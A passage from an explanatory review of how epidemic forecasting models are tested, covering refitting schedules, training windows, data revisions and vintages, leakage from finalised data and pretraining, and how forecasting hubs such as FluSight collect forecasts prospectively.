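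This comparison changes two things at once, because the new model is refitted and also separates the search terms. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) makes it easier to see what matters besides refitting. ARGO adds CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks to the inputs and refits weekly on the latest 104 weeks. Yang and colleagues refitted most of its competitors on the same two-year window, including AR(3), a regression on the last three CDC figures. The table gives each method's RMSE divided by that of the persistence baseline.

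| Method | Search data | Recent CDC figures as input | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, not refitted weekly | Combined | Only from 2014–15 | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Santillana and colleagues | Separate terms | No | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| AR(3) | None | Yes | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Google Flu Trends plus AR(3) | Combined | Yes | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | Separate terms | Yes | 0.61 | 0.69 |

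The four methods with weekly refits range from 0.61 to 0.96, so the choice of inputs matters a lot even when the refitting schedule is the same. In 2012–13, three of the four did worse than repeating last week's figure. Because the table has no frozen version of ARGO, it can't show how much of ARGO's advantage comes from refitting.

The fourth row is an example of a cheaper option. There, the old Google model stays as it was, and a small regression learns each week how much weight its estimate deserves. Hoffman and colleagues call this kind of correction recalibrating, as opposed to refitting a model or retaining it unchanged. They compare the options with a formula from investment theory:

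$$U=-E(\mathrm{MSE})-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma_P^2-\frac{\theta}{2}\sigma_\mu^2.$$

Here $E(\mathrm{MSE})$ is the expected squared error, $\sigma_P^2$ is its variance from random sampling, and $\sigma_\mu^2$ is the extra variance from not knowing how well the correction will work. The constants $\lambda$ and $\theta$ represent how much the user dislikes each kind of uncertainty. Refitting costs more, which leaves less of a fixed budget for collecting data, but it avoids the last term. Hoffman and colleagues designed the formula for estimating statistical relations from predicted data, so it would need adapting for forecasts. In their application to Google Flu Trends, they conclude that keeping the old model is rarely reasonable.

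Google retrained its original Flu Trends method for 2013–14, and for 2014–15 it introduced a model that took in CDC's data during the season. Yang and colleagues report that the service's RMSE fell from 4.45 times the baseline's in 2012–13 to 0.99 times in 2013–14 and 0.70 times in 2014–15. Google discontinued the service in 2015.

### Retail forecasts lose little without retraining

The largest experiments on retraining frequency come from retail, where the gains were much smaller. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) used daily sales of 28,298 Walmart product series and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. All ten models were global, meaning one model is fitted to every series in a dataset. Zanotti tested each one over a full year on an expanding window, with forecasts up to 28 days or 13 weeks ahead and refits ranging from weekly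 to none.

The error of most models' point forecasts grew by less than 5% when the models were not retrained at all during the year. On the weekly data, some models improved when they were refitted less often. Quantile forecasts were more sensitive, and on the daily data they became steadily worse as the interval between refits grew, by up to 5 or 6%. Zanotti found that the best interval for each daily series was typically three to four weeks for point forecasts but about two weeks for quantile forecasts. The quantile results are more relevant to epidemics because forecasting hubs score quantiles.

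Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%, and not retraining cut it by about 90%, though the savings were much smaller for neural networks on the daily data. Zanotti estimated that, with computing at $3.50 an hour, daily forecasts for a retailer of Walmart's size would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 without retraining.

Refitting less often also keeps forecasts steadier. In a follow-up study that went beyond retail, Zanotti measured how much the forecast for a given date changed from one origin to the next. For most global models, point forecasts changed less when the models were retrained less often. Two traditional methods that fit each series separately, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, also gave steadier forecasts when refitted less often, but their accuracy fell consistently. A hospital that plans staffing around a forecast would value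 steadier forecasts too, provided they aren't steady merely because they miss a new wave.

*Demand forecasting for platelet usage*, a study of hospital demand, found a similar difference between methods. Daily retraining halved the percentage error of ARIMA and greatly improved a lasso regression. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a recurrent neural network gained less.

The retail accuracy results are most relevant to a well-established seasonal disease with unchanged reporting. Zanotti attributes them to stable demand and explicitly assumes no strong drift, which corresponds to a small $q$ in the toy model. If $q$ is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, freezing the model for 100 steps adds only 0.005 to the squared error, and the RMSE is almost the same with or without refits. That assumption doesn't hold for an epidemic model fitted before a new variant arrives. Retailers also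 have thousands of products whose sales change for different reasons, whereas a variant or a new testing rule can affect every state within weeks. The findings on computing time should carry over better, because they depend mainly on the number of fits.

### Do longer windows help in epidemics?

The available tests give conflicting results. *Generalized additive model integrating multi-source data for short-term influenza forecasting in Shenzhen* compared training windows of 28, 52 and 78 weeks, and forecasts were better when the window included more of the older data. Over horizons of one to three weeks, $R^2$ ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 with 28 weeks of data, 0.58 to 0.78 with 52 weeks and 0.74 to 0.85 with 78 weeks. A 28-week window covers only about half a year, so it may not contain a complete influenza season.

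Lyu and colleagues tested the 100-observation window in SpatialEpiBench by doubling it on five datasets, keeping the refit interval, inputs and hyperparameters the same. For each dataset, the same method was best under both windows, and they report its RMSE.

| Dataset | Best method | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 cases (JHUcase) | DLinear, a linear model | 0.914 | 0.818 |
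| US influenza-like illness (ILI2019) | STGCN, a graph neural network | 0.824 | 0.811 |
| US COVID-19 admissions (HHShosp) | ARIMA | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Italian COVID-19 cases (ITAcase) | Persistence | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| US RSV admissions (RSVnet) | TusoAI model without spatial information | 0.687 | 0.711 |

The error fell by about 10% for US COVID-19 cases and rose by 3.5% for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). TusoAI, an AI system, had produced the winning RSV model through an automated search. The Italian result can't be used to judge the effect of window length, because persistence has no parameters to fit. More importantly, the table covers only the winning models. A large neural network that did badly with 100 observations might have improved a great deal with 200 and still not won.

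Short windows can also be a problem for methods that combine other forecasts. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* examined ensembles of US influenza forecasts from 2022 to 2025, including one that weighted its member models by their accuracy over the previous six weeks. That ensemble beat an unweighted median in the first two seasons, sometimes only marginally, but did worse in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed rapidly. The median has no weights that could become outdated. The study suggests that even shorter windows might suit such a season, but they would make the weights noisier.

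### Computing time and the common schedule

An agency that refits its model every eight days spreads the work over years, but a researcher who tests that schedule on a 2,000-day series has to run about 240 fits for each horizon in one experiment. SpatialEpiBench fits a separate model for each horizon, so the total also grows with the number of horizons.

Lyu and colleagues stopped any run that took more than 24 hours. GraphWaveNet, a neural network originally designed for road traffic, exceeded that limit at every horizon on three daily datasets (one of doctor visits and two of insurance claims), so it has no scores for them. The missing scores reflect the time limit and the hardware, which included graphics cards first sold in 2018, and are not evidence that the model forecasts badly. An agency would need only the latest fit, so it could probably still use the model.

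A more serious objection is that the protocol may handicap models that need a lot of data. Every method gets the same short window, which may be far too short for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with ARGO, which has 152 input coefficients but only 104 weeks of training data. They had planned to tune several penalty settings, but the results were so noisy that they fixed two at zero and made the other two equal.

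Lyu and colleagues reply that a common schedule is meant to measure robustness across many targets, and that this does not require every model to be at its best on every dataset. This is a fair defence of the test as a comparison under equal conditions, but a weaker one of any broader conclusion that these models can't beat persistence, because an agency could give each model the window that suits it. A test could do the same by tuning window length as a hyperparameter for each method, using data from before the first origin. This would require a longer history before testing could start, which many outbreak datasets don't have.

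### Models that are never refitted

A time-series foundation model, a newer type of forecaster, is a neural network that a developer trains once on a large collection of series, often from many fields. Others can then apply it to a new series without changing its parameters. In a rolling test it is a frozen model, so a refitting schedule has no effect on its forecasts.

Such a model does not necessarily lose accuracy as quickly as a small frozen model. If its input covers the last 100 weeks, it can infer the current growth rate from them, so the lookback window partly replaces the training window that other models use. Like any frozen model, though, it can use new input only in ways it learned in training.

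Users can also fine-tune a foundation model, which means continuing its training on their own data. The parameters then depend on local data that become outdated, so the refitting schedule matters again. Starting from the developer's original parameters at each origin is the closest equivalent to retraining from scratch. Starting from the previous origin's parameters takes less compute, but it carries over whatever the model learned from older data. A new release from the developer is also a refit, and a fair test can use it only at origins after its training data end.

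The developer's training data matter too. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining improved influenza forecasts most at three and four weeks ahead, especially when the pretraining data came from a closely related source, such as influenza admissions. They also pretrained on weekly COVID-19 deaths up to early 2025, when their influenza series ends. For a strict test, such a source must also stop at the forecast origin, even though it covers another disease, because both series reflect how people behaved in the same weeks.

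## Which data could the forecaster have seen on the day?

On any day, a health authority has published only part of the data it will eventually report for the past few weeks. A rolling test on finalised data therefore lets the model use figures that nobody had at the forecast origin, however often the researcher refits it.

### How published figures change

Reporting delay is the time between an event and the first published figure for its date, and revision is any later change to that figure. A short delay does not guarantee small revisions. In the 2020 US data that McDonald and colleagues used, case counts arrived after one day, but authorities often revised them without warning. Results from a survey that asked people whether they knew anyone sick in their community arrived after two days and then hardly changed.

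*An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a public database, built by the Delphi research group, that stores every version of more than 170 US series. For series based on medical insurance claims, the first figure typically differed from the final one by more than 10%, and figures took about 30 days to settle within 5% of their final values. Most of these revisions come from backfill, the gradual arrival of late records. Backfill in claims data is regular enough for a modeller to correct, but the correction has to differ by place. Early figures for doctor visits were too high in Arizona in June 2020 and too low in New York that June and July.

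Corrections to cases and deaths are harder to anticipate. On 16 July 2020, San Antonio added 4,810 cases that a reporting problem had held back over the previous two weeks. Around Charlotte, North Carolina, the case series showed a spike until a major correction reduced it on 19 October 2020. A forecaster working the day before that correction saw a steep rise that does not appear in the series researchers download today. Holidays also distort the data. Reported cases dip at Thanksgiving and New Year because health departments close, and the share of doctor visits that involve COVID-19 jumps in the same weeks because people put off routine appointments.

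Revisions can also differ between diseases in the same country. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that early figures for COVID-19 admissions went through several rounds of revision during one season, but any day's figure for influenza or RSV changed at most once. A test on finalised data would probably make the COVID-19 forecasts look better than they were and change the other results much less.

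### Rebuilding the data of a past date

A database can recover the figures available on a past date only if it keeps old figures when new ones arrive. Delphi's database attaches two dates to every figure: the "time value", when the events happened, and the "issue date", when Delphi published the figure. A revision adds a record with the same time value and a later issue date. For each time value, an "as of" query for date $t$ returns the record with the latest issue date on or before $t$. Together, these records are the data vintage of date $t$.

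In this invented example, an authority publishes weekly admissions one week late and revises them as more hospitals report.

| Admissions in | Published in week 2 | Published in week 3 | Published in week 4 | Finalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 2 | – | 104 | 125 | 130 |
| Week 3 | – | – | 120 | 150 |

An "as of" query for week 4 returns 100, 125 and 120 admissions for the previous three weeks, so the outbreak seems to have peaked. In the finalised counts for those weeks, admissions are still climbing, at 100, 130 and 150. The persistence baseline forecasts 120 for week 4 from the vintage and 150 from the finalised data. If week 4 ends with 170 admissions, the forecasts miss by 50 and 20, so using the finalised data cuts the measured error by 60% with the same method and origin.

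Moving the origin forward does not help, because the same thing happens again at week 5 and week 6. If $x_s^{(v)}$ is the figure for week $s$ in the version current at date $v$, a forecaster at origin $t$ can use

$$\{x_s^{(v)} : s\le t,\ v\le t\}.$$

A rolling test on finalised data enforces the first condition and breaks the second. SpatialEpiBench, whose refitting schedule is otherwise strict, has this weakness.

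How much finalised data distorts a comparison depends on which models receive it. If every model does, all the errors will probably look too small, but the ratios between them may change less. If a new model receives finalised data and its competitors submitted their forecasts in real time, only the new model benefits.

A test can meet both conditions and still handle revisions badly. Suppose admissions are steady at 100 a week, the first report always contains 80 of them, and the missing 20 arrive a week later. In the vintage of any origin, all weeks except the newest are complete. A model fitted to that vintage learns that next week's figure will be about the same as this week's, so it takes the newest figure, 80, and forecasts 80. A model trained on the first report for each past week learns to multiply by 1.25 and forecasts 100. Both models used only data available at the origin. Reinhart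 and colleagues recommend training on early versions for this reason. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes a similar rule, under which the inputs of an old training example keep the values they had at that example's origin.

The researcher must also choose which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. Ahmed distinguishes the first published value from the one current a fixed time later, 180 days by default. A hospital manager who wants to know how many patients will actually arrive needs the later value, so a forecast can deserve a good score even if it missed the first published value.

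### McDonald and colleagues ran the same test on both versions

McDonald and colleagues measured how using finalised data changes a test's results. They were testing whether extra data sources improve forecasts of COVID-19 case rates. They made forecasts for 306 US hospital referral regions (groups of counties that share a hospital system) every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, at each horizon from 7 to 21 days.

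Their basic model predicts each quantile of the future case rate from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. For region $\ell$, origin $t$, horizon $h$ and quantile level $\tau$,

$$Q_\tau(Y_{\ell,t+h})=\alpha_{h,\tau}+\sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_{j,h,\tau}\,Y_{\ell,t-7j},$$

where $Y$ is the seven-day average of new cases per 100,000 people. They estimated the coefficients by quantile regression, which places a line so that a share $\tau$ of the training outcomes falls below it. With 15 horizons and seven quantile levels, each origin required 105 such regressions. Every regression used 21 days of data from all 306 regions, or 6,426 training examples, taken from that day's vintage. The next day they discarded the coefficients and fitted again.

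Five more models each added one other source, with the same three lags. Two used insurance claims processed by Change Healthcare, one through counts of visits for COVID-like symptoms (CHNG-CLI) and the other through counts of visits with confirmed COVID-19. A third used DV-CLI, which also counted visits for COVID-like symptoms but drew on claims from other health systems. The fourth used the survey about sick acquaintances, and the fifth used Google searches for loss of smell or taste.

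All six models beat a persistence baseline on mean WIS, by about 20% at best and by about 10% at the longest horizons. When McDonald and colleagues repeated the experiment with finalised data for both fitting and forecasting, the results looked up to 10% better, which is a large distortion relative to the models' advantage over persistence.

The order of the models also changed. On finalised data, CHNG-CLI and DV-CLI performed about equally, as one would expect of two measures of the same thing, and CHNG-CLI easily beat the basic model. On vintage data, DV-CLI still helped, but CHNG-CLI, whose early figures were revised more heavily, did no better than the basic model. A researcher with only the finalised results might have recommended either source to a health agency, though CHNG-CLI would have been close to useless for these forecasts.

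The vintage test measured CHNG-CLI together with a simple way of using it, so the result does not make CHNG-CLI a poor source in general. McDonald and colleagues did not try to correct for backfill and expected that doing so would help the claims-based models. CHNG-CLI also did well on vintage data in a second task, predicting which regions would see cases rise by at least 25% in a week.

McDonald and colleagues made one exception to their own rule by using the finalised values of Google's search data with no delay. Google began publishing the data only in September 2020, and throughout that year they arrived at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues argued that the delay was avoidable and that the values had no reason to change. The Google model was the only one that beat the basic model on average when cases were rising. Since a week's delay matters most during a rise, some of that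 success may come from data that forecasters did not yet have.

### An AI system's 11% gain over the CDC ensemble

Forecasting hubs keep the forecasts that teams submitted, so a researcher can run a new model on a past season and compare its scores with theirs. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues did this for COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025; published in Nature in 2026). Their system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), uses a large language model to rewrite forecasting programs repeatedly and a search algorithm to choose which versions to develop further.

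The test used a rolling origin. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for a program that did well on the preceding six weeks, then used it to forecast admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. But all the data came from the version available on 1 May 2025, near the end of the season. The paper acknowledges that this meant "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". ERA's mean WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the 29.1 of the CDC hub's ensemble, whose teams had used the data available each week.

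In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained the forecasts from Aygün and colleagues and sorted them by how much the last data point before each forecast later changed. Each case is one state or territory in one week. The relative WIS is ERA's mean WIS divided by the ensemble's.

| Later revision of the last data point | Share of cases | Relative WIS | Relative WIS with all smaller revisions included |
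|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble scored equally well where revisions barely changed the last figure, but ERA scored 31% better where they changed it by more than a quarter. The nine cases with the largest absolute revisions, out of 1,430, produced 20% of ERA's overall gain, with a mean WIS of 88 for ERA and 189 for the ensemble. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024, in the holiday period when reporting is least reliable, produced 28% of the gain.

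Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole improvement. The table is strong evidence that leakage explains much of it. Percentage revisions tend to be largest in small states, which might differ from large ones in other ways, but sorting by the absolute number of admissions gives a similar pattern, with a relative WIS of 1.01 for revisions of at most one admission and 0.81 for revisions of more than 25. The evidence is less clear for revisions between 1% and 25%, where ERA was 5 to 10% better, because the table doesn't show how much of that gain came from leakage and how much from skill. Rerunning ERA's search on each week's vintage would test this directly.

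Such a test could also make ERA look worse than the table suggests. A team that expects revisions has to widen its intervals every week, including weeks when no revision comes, and the WIS penalises wider intervals. ERA selected its programs on data that would hardly change, so they did not need this extra width. Even where the scores in the first row are equal, ERA may therefore have had some advantage from the finalised data.

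In the *Peer Review File* (2026) that Nature published with the paper, one referee came close to identifying the problem. The referee asked for plots of the actual forecasts, to check that the system had not simply been lucky in a period when low, flat predictions score well. The authors supplied them. In the published supplement, Bracher and Funk noticed that the ensemble's forecasts often started some distance from the preceding data, especially for Washington DC and Puerto Rico. One would expect this if the ensemble had started from figures that later changed.

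Bracher and Funk promise to link to any reply from the original authors, but their manuscript does not list one. They do not dispute that ERA can forecast well. Even matching the ensemble is difficult, and a revised version of ERA led the hubs' rankings in real-time competition in 2025–26.

### When finalised data are a reasonable choice

Some questions are about the disease rather than what an agency could have done on a given day. In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether case counts help to predict hospital admissions up to 28 days ahead. People usually test positive before they enter hospital, so case counts ought to give early warning. For California and Massachusetts, they compared models that used only past admissions with models that also used cases. They refitted the models every week on an expanding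 window, taking all the data from the version of 26 July 2022.

Reich and colleagues deliberately chose this version to see how the models would perform if complete data were available immediately. Each Monday's fit included that Monday's count, although in practice the newest one to three days would have been missing. Even so, adding case data did not consistently improve the forecasts. Models that dated cases by the day authorities reported them were about as accurate as models without cases, and models that dated them by the day of the test, which is closer to infection, were less accurate overall. In Massachusetts, the test-date models were the best in 13 of 15 weeks in the winter of 2021–22, but in the other two, near the January peak, they predicted a continued rise and were badly wrong.

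The argument for using finalised data is that they make a negative result more convincing. If cases do not improve the forecasts when they are complete and immediate, they should help even less when they are late and partial. A positive result would have been much weaker evidence, because the benefit might have disappeared with the data available on the day. This risk was greater for cases dated by test, which were revised more heavily than those dated by report.

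The reasoning has a gap, though, because finalised data also improve the model without cases, by completing its admissions series. If admissions are badly incomplete at the origin and another source is not, that source can help in real time by filling in the recent past, even if it adds nothing once admissions are complete. Reinhart and colleagues suggest using claims data in this way while authorities are still correcting cases and deaths. A study on finalised data can't detect this benefit.

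### Leaks through scaling, smoothing and selection

Even a test with perfect vintages can leak information through the way a researcher prepares the series. Neural networks usually work better when their inputs have a similar size, so researchers rescale each series, for example by dividing it by its maximum. If the maximum comes from the whole series, the scaled values contain information about the future. Suppose a state's weekly admissions have peaked at 500 by the origin and will peak at 2,000 two months later. Dividing by 2,000 makes the highest value so far 0.25. A model that has learned that every series eventually reaches 1 can then predict a later wave four times as large.

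Calculating the scale from data available at the forecast origin avoids this problem. In their influenza study, Jafari and colleagues calculated each region's median and spread from the training period only and reused them for validation and testing. They also used the version of each series available on the forecast date, and criticised widely used influenza benchmarks for ignoring revisions.

Smoothing can also introduce data the forecaster could not have seen on the day. A seven-day average centred on today includes the next three days. McDonald and colleagues used a trailing average, which includes only today and the six days before. Filling a gap by drawing a line between the values on either side also uses a later value.

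Outbreak boundaries are another source of leakage, because the start and end of an outbreak are much easier to mark on a finished curve than while cases are rising. If a benchmark begins each series at a start date chosen afterwards, every rise in the test data is the start of a real outbreak. A forecaster at the time would also have seen rises that did not become outbreaks, so a model that always predicts further growth will score better in the benchmark than in use.

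Labels added afterwards are harmless if they are used only to group the scores, like the outbreak labels in SpatialEpiBench. McDonald and colleagues grouped their results this way into rising, falling and flat periods. But an agency can't use the grouped scores to choose a model for next week, because nobody knows yet which label that week will get. Scoring only the weeks in which cases rose would also favour models that always predict a rise.

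Researchers can carry information from the test period back to the model. Reich and colleagues chose their models on forecasts made up to June 2021 and avoided looking closely at later data. When they first scored the later forecasts, several models performed unexpectedly badly. Authorities had begun to report zero cases at weekends and on holidays, from July 2021 in Massachusetts and April 2022 in California. The researchers changed how they smoothed the data, reran the forecasts for the earlier period and selected new models. They acknowledge that this breaks the usual rule against revising models after seeing test results, and that it could lead to overfitting. They argue that a forecaster at the time would have noticed the zeros and made a similar change. This is plausible, but that forecaster would have issued some bad forecasts first.

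### Pretrained models may already have seen the outbreak

An "as of" query controls what data a researcher gives to a model but, as Ahmed points out, it can't remove what a pretrained model learned before the test began. For example, a foundation model trained in 2025 may already have learned from data on the winter of 2021–22, so that winter may not be unknown to it even if the researcher uses the right vintages.

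Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the training data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included related series from the same dates. They traced the data behind 22 published foundation models and found 401 datasets, only 6% of which had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Overlap is hard to spot because archives rename, rescale and shorten each other's datasets. According to Aygün and colleagues, in August 2025 GIFT-Eval, a leading general forecasting benchmark, changed its definition of a model that has not seen the test data, because leakage had become widespread.

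Outsiders often can't check what data a model was trained on. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) notes that developers of the models it examines disclose their training data in summary at best. This makes it hard to interpret results such as those in *EpiCastBench* (2026), where foundation models outperformed the competing methods across a range of epidemic datasets, including COVID-19, measles, dengue and influenza. The models may have done so because they learned in pretraining how epidemics usually develop, or because their pretraining data included some of these epidemics. Accuracy on past outbreaks alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

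Two experiments show that indirect leakage can be large. Meyer and colleagues describe one by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast the number of metro passengers in Madrid with a model that had not been trained on any metro data. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training data on buses, roads and trains stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it. This was close to a worst case, since nearly all the training series rose and fell with metro passenger numbers.

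Meyer and colleagues ran the other experiment themselves, with leaked information making up a much smaller share of the training data. They trained two versions of a small neural network on 484 series, seven of them stock indices. The indices ended in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020 in the other. Both versions then forecast a different index, the S&P 500, through the COVID-19 crash. Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was about 217 for the version with indices ending in 2019 and 190 for the other, which is 12% lower. After that date the errors were almost equal, so the benefit was limited to the shock that all the indices shared. Tests of epidemic forecasters are likely to be vulnerable in the same way, since a new variant also affects many series at once.

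Direct leakage seems to matter less in the best test of it so far. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) studied daily rainfall at US weather stations. They compared stations whose records were confirmed to be in the training files of Chronos, a family of foundation models, with nearby stations whose records were not. Chronos was no better on the records it had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each record was to predict, they estimated that any hidden advantage was at most about 5 to 6% of the model's prediction loss. They then deliberately added copies of test series to the training data. Most of the models they tried needed between 8 and 80 exposures to a copied series before they predicted it measurably better. Chronos had probably been trained on each day of the rainfall records about once.

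This is good evidence that overlap doesn't always ruin a test, but it covers only one variable and barely tests indirect leakage. The stations outside the training data were typically 39 km from a station in it and had recorded many of the same storms. Both groups therefore benefited from related data, and the comparison measured only what a station's own record added. In epidemic forecasting, related data may be a greater concern than direct overlap. A model trained without Ohio's admissions may still have trained on Ohio's deaths, or on Michigan's admissions, from the same winter.

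Meyer and colleagues propose testing all the models in a comparison only on dates later than the newest training data of any of them. Later data can be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to leakage. In the rainfall study, records from after the models' release were easier to predict, and this effect was about twice as large as the difference between the two groups of stations. Scoring all the models on the same later dates deals with most of this problem, but it leaves very little test data for a seasonal disease. If the newest model's training data run to the summer of 2025, the only complete influenza season available for testing by late 2026 is 2025–26, and adding a newer model moves the cut-off later.

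## Why do forecasting hubs collect forecasts before the outcome is known?

A team that submits a forecast before the outcome exists can't have trained on the outcome, used later revisions of the data or picked its method because it suited that season. A prospective test therefore prevents all three kinds of leakage at once, while a vintage backtest has to prevent each one separately. Forecasting hubs run prospective tests every week, partly because health agencies want to use the forecasts and partly to compare methods.

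### A hub's week

Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, describe the first year of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, in which teams predicted weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries. Its weekly cycle had five steps:

1. On Sunday, the data for the week just ended were complete.
2. Teams had two days to run their models and upload a file with up to 23 quantiles for each country, outcome and horizon they chose to forecast.
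3. Software checked the file. Quantiles had to rise with their level, counts had to be whole numbers of zero or more, and dates and places had to follow the hub's format.
4. The hub combined the valid forecasts into an ensemble for each of 256 targets (two outcomes, 32 countries and four weekly horizons) and published it next to the individual forecasts.
5. As the outcomes arrived over the following weeks, the hub scored the stored forecasts.

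The next Sunday, the cycle started again with a new origin. A hub therefore runs a rolling-origin test in real time, with a step of one week. Its public archive keeps time-stamped copies of the forecasts, so a team can't replace a bad one unnoticed.

The European hub first built its ensemble by averaging the teams' quantiles, but a few outlying forecasts made the intervals extremely wide. If five teams put the 0.9 quantile at 120, 130, 140, 150 and 900 deaths, the mean is 288 but the median is only 140. The hub switched to the median in July 2021, a year after the US COVID-19 hub did.

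Hubs also have to decide how to handle outcome data that are later revised. Sherratt and colleagues dropped forecasts made around any data point that later changed by more than 5%. This keeps reporting errors out of the scores, but it also removes some of the weeks when live forecasting was hardest. The US hub's evaluation instead scored forecasts against one late version of the data.

FluSight, which has a Wednesday deadline, now works in much the same way. In 2024–25, teams predicted admissions for the current week and the next three, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, by one of the participating teams, lists 53 areas: the whole country, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. With 23 quantiles for each area and week, a complete submission contained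 4,876 numbers. CDC's ensemble is the unweighted median of the submitted quantiles.

### From a prize contest to a weekly service

In the early 2010s, many groups had influenza models, but most published their results months or years after the season, and each used its own targets and error measures. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, describes this as the background to CDC's first forecasting contest, the Predict the Influenza Season Challenge of 2013–14.

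*Results from the … Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which teams had to submit nine forecasts, one every two weeks, of the influenza season's start, peak, length and intensity. Teams had to use a digital data source, such as Twitter posts or Google searches. Three judges awarded 65 of the 100 basic points for the forecasts and most of the rest for the method, and the winner received $75,000. Sixteen individuals or teams registered, and nine submitted every forecast.

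In CDC's first forecasting exercise, the median forecast on 2 December 2013 predicted a peak in the week beginning 26 January. The peak came in late December, and only one of the 13 forecasts was within a week of it. CDC has repeated the exercise every season since, except in 2020–21, when COVID-19 disrupted the influenza season.

In 2015, several US agencies launched a similar challenge for dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 teams' forecasts for Iquitos in Peru and San Juan in Puerto Rico. The teams first submitted forecasts for four training seasons, 2005–06 to 2008–09. After finalizing their models, the teams received more data and had at most two weeks to submit forecasts for the next four seasons.

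The last of those seasons had ended before the challenge began, so this was not a prospective test. Withholding the data and setting a short deadline limited how much a team could tune its model to the known outcomes. But teams needed data from each test season to make forecasts late in that season, and the organisers had to trust them not to use data from after the forecast date. Johansson and colleagues note that no dengue forecast in routine use had a documented record of accuracy in real time.

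The COVID-19 pandemic greatly expanded live forecasting. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the US COVID-19 hub in April 2020, and by May 2022 it had collected forecasts from 110 models. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* followed 13 teams for ten weeks from October 2020. The European hub began in March 2021. When FluSight resumed in 2021–22, it asked for the same 23 quantiles as the COVID-19 hubs.

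### What live submission adds to a vintage backtest

In a vintage backtest, a researcher who knows how the season went can keep trying methods until one does well. Suppose someone tries 20 methods that are all exactly as good as a hub's ensemble, and each one's relative WIS over a season varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. If these variations are independent and roughly normal, the best of the 20 will have an expected relative WIS of about 0.91. In the next season, its expected relative WIS is 1. The apparent 9% gain comes from selecting the luckiest method, even though no future data entered any of the models.

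Careful researchers choose a model on one period and test it on another, but they can still go back and choose again after seeing the test results. Reich and colleagues did this in their study of case data after seeing bad forecasts in the test period. A hub would have kept those forecasts on record because it collects forecasts before the outcome is known.

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, CDC's analysis of weighted influenza ensembles, contains a real example of the problem. It took the forecasts that teams had submitted live and combined them afterwards in six ways, weighting each model by its scores over the previous 2, 4 or 6 weeks. The table gives the WIS of three of these ensembles for national admissions, divided by that of the unweighted median. Each of the three was the best of the six in one season.

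| Ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | **0.97** | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | **0.91** | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | **0.80** |

Choosing the best method after each season gives gains of 3%, 9% and 20%, but an agency has to choose before the season starts. If CDC had used the best method of 2022–23 in the following season, its forecasts would have scored 11% worse than the unweighted median. The best method of 2023–24 would have scored 8% worse than the unweighted median in 2024–25. The first choice was unlucky, since the 4-week median only narrowly beat the 6-week median in 2022–23. The study concludes that the unweighted median may be the better choice until a weighting method wins more consistently.

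Live submission doesn't remove luck from the rankings, however. When 30 teams compete, the top team was probably lucky, so its next season is better evidence of its skill than the one it won. Evaluators can also pick the weeks or measures that produce the most striking result. The German and Polish study guarded against this by preregistering, which means recording the study plan in advance.

The deadlines also have exceptions. In the US COVID-19 hub, teams submitted or changed 230 of 3,555 forecasts (6%) more than a day after the deadline. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) accepted these in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* because the teams declared that they were correcting coding errors and had used only data from before the deadline. The hub also required any team with several versions of a model to name in advance the one that would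 count.

### Hubs leave retraining to the teams

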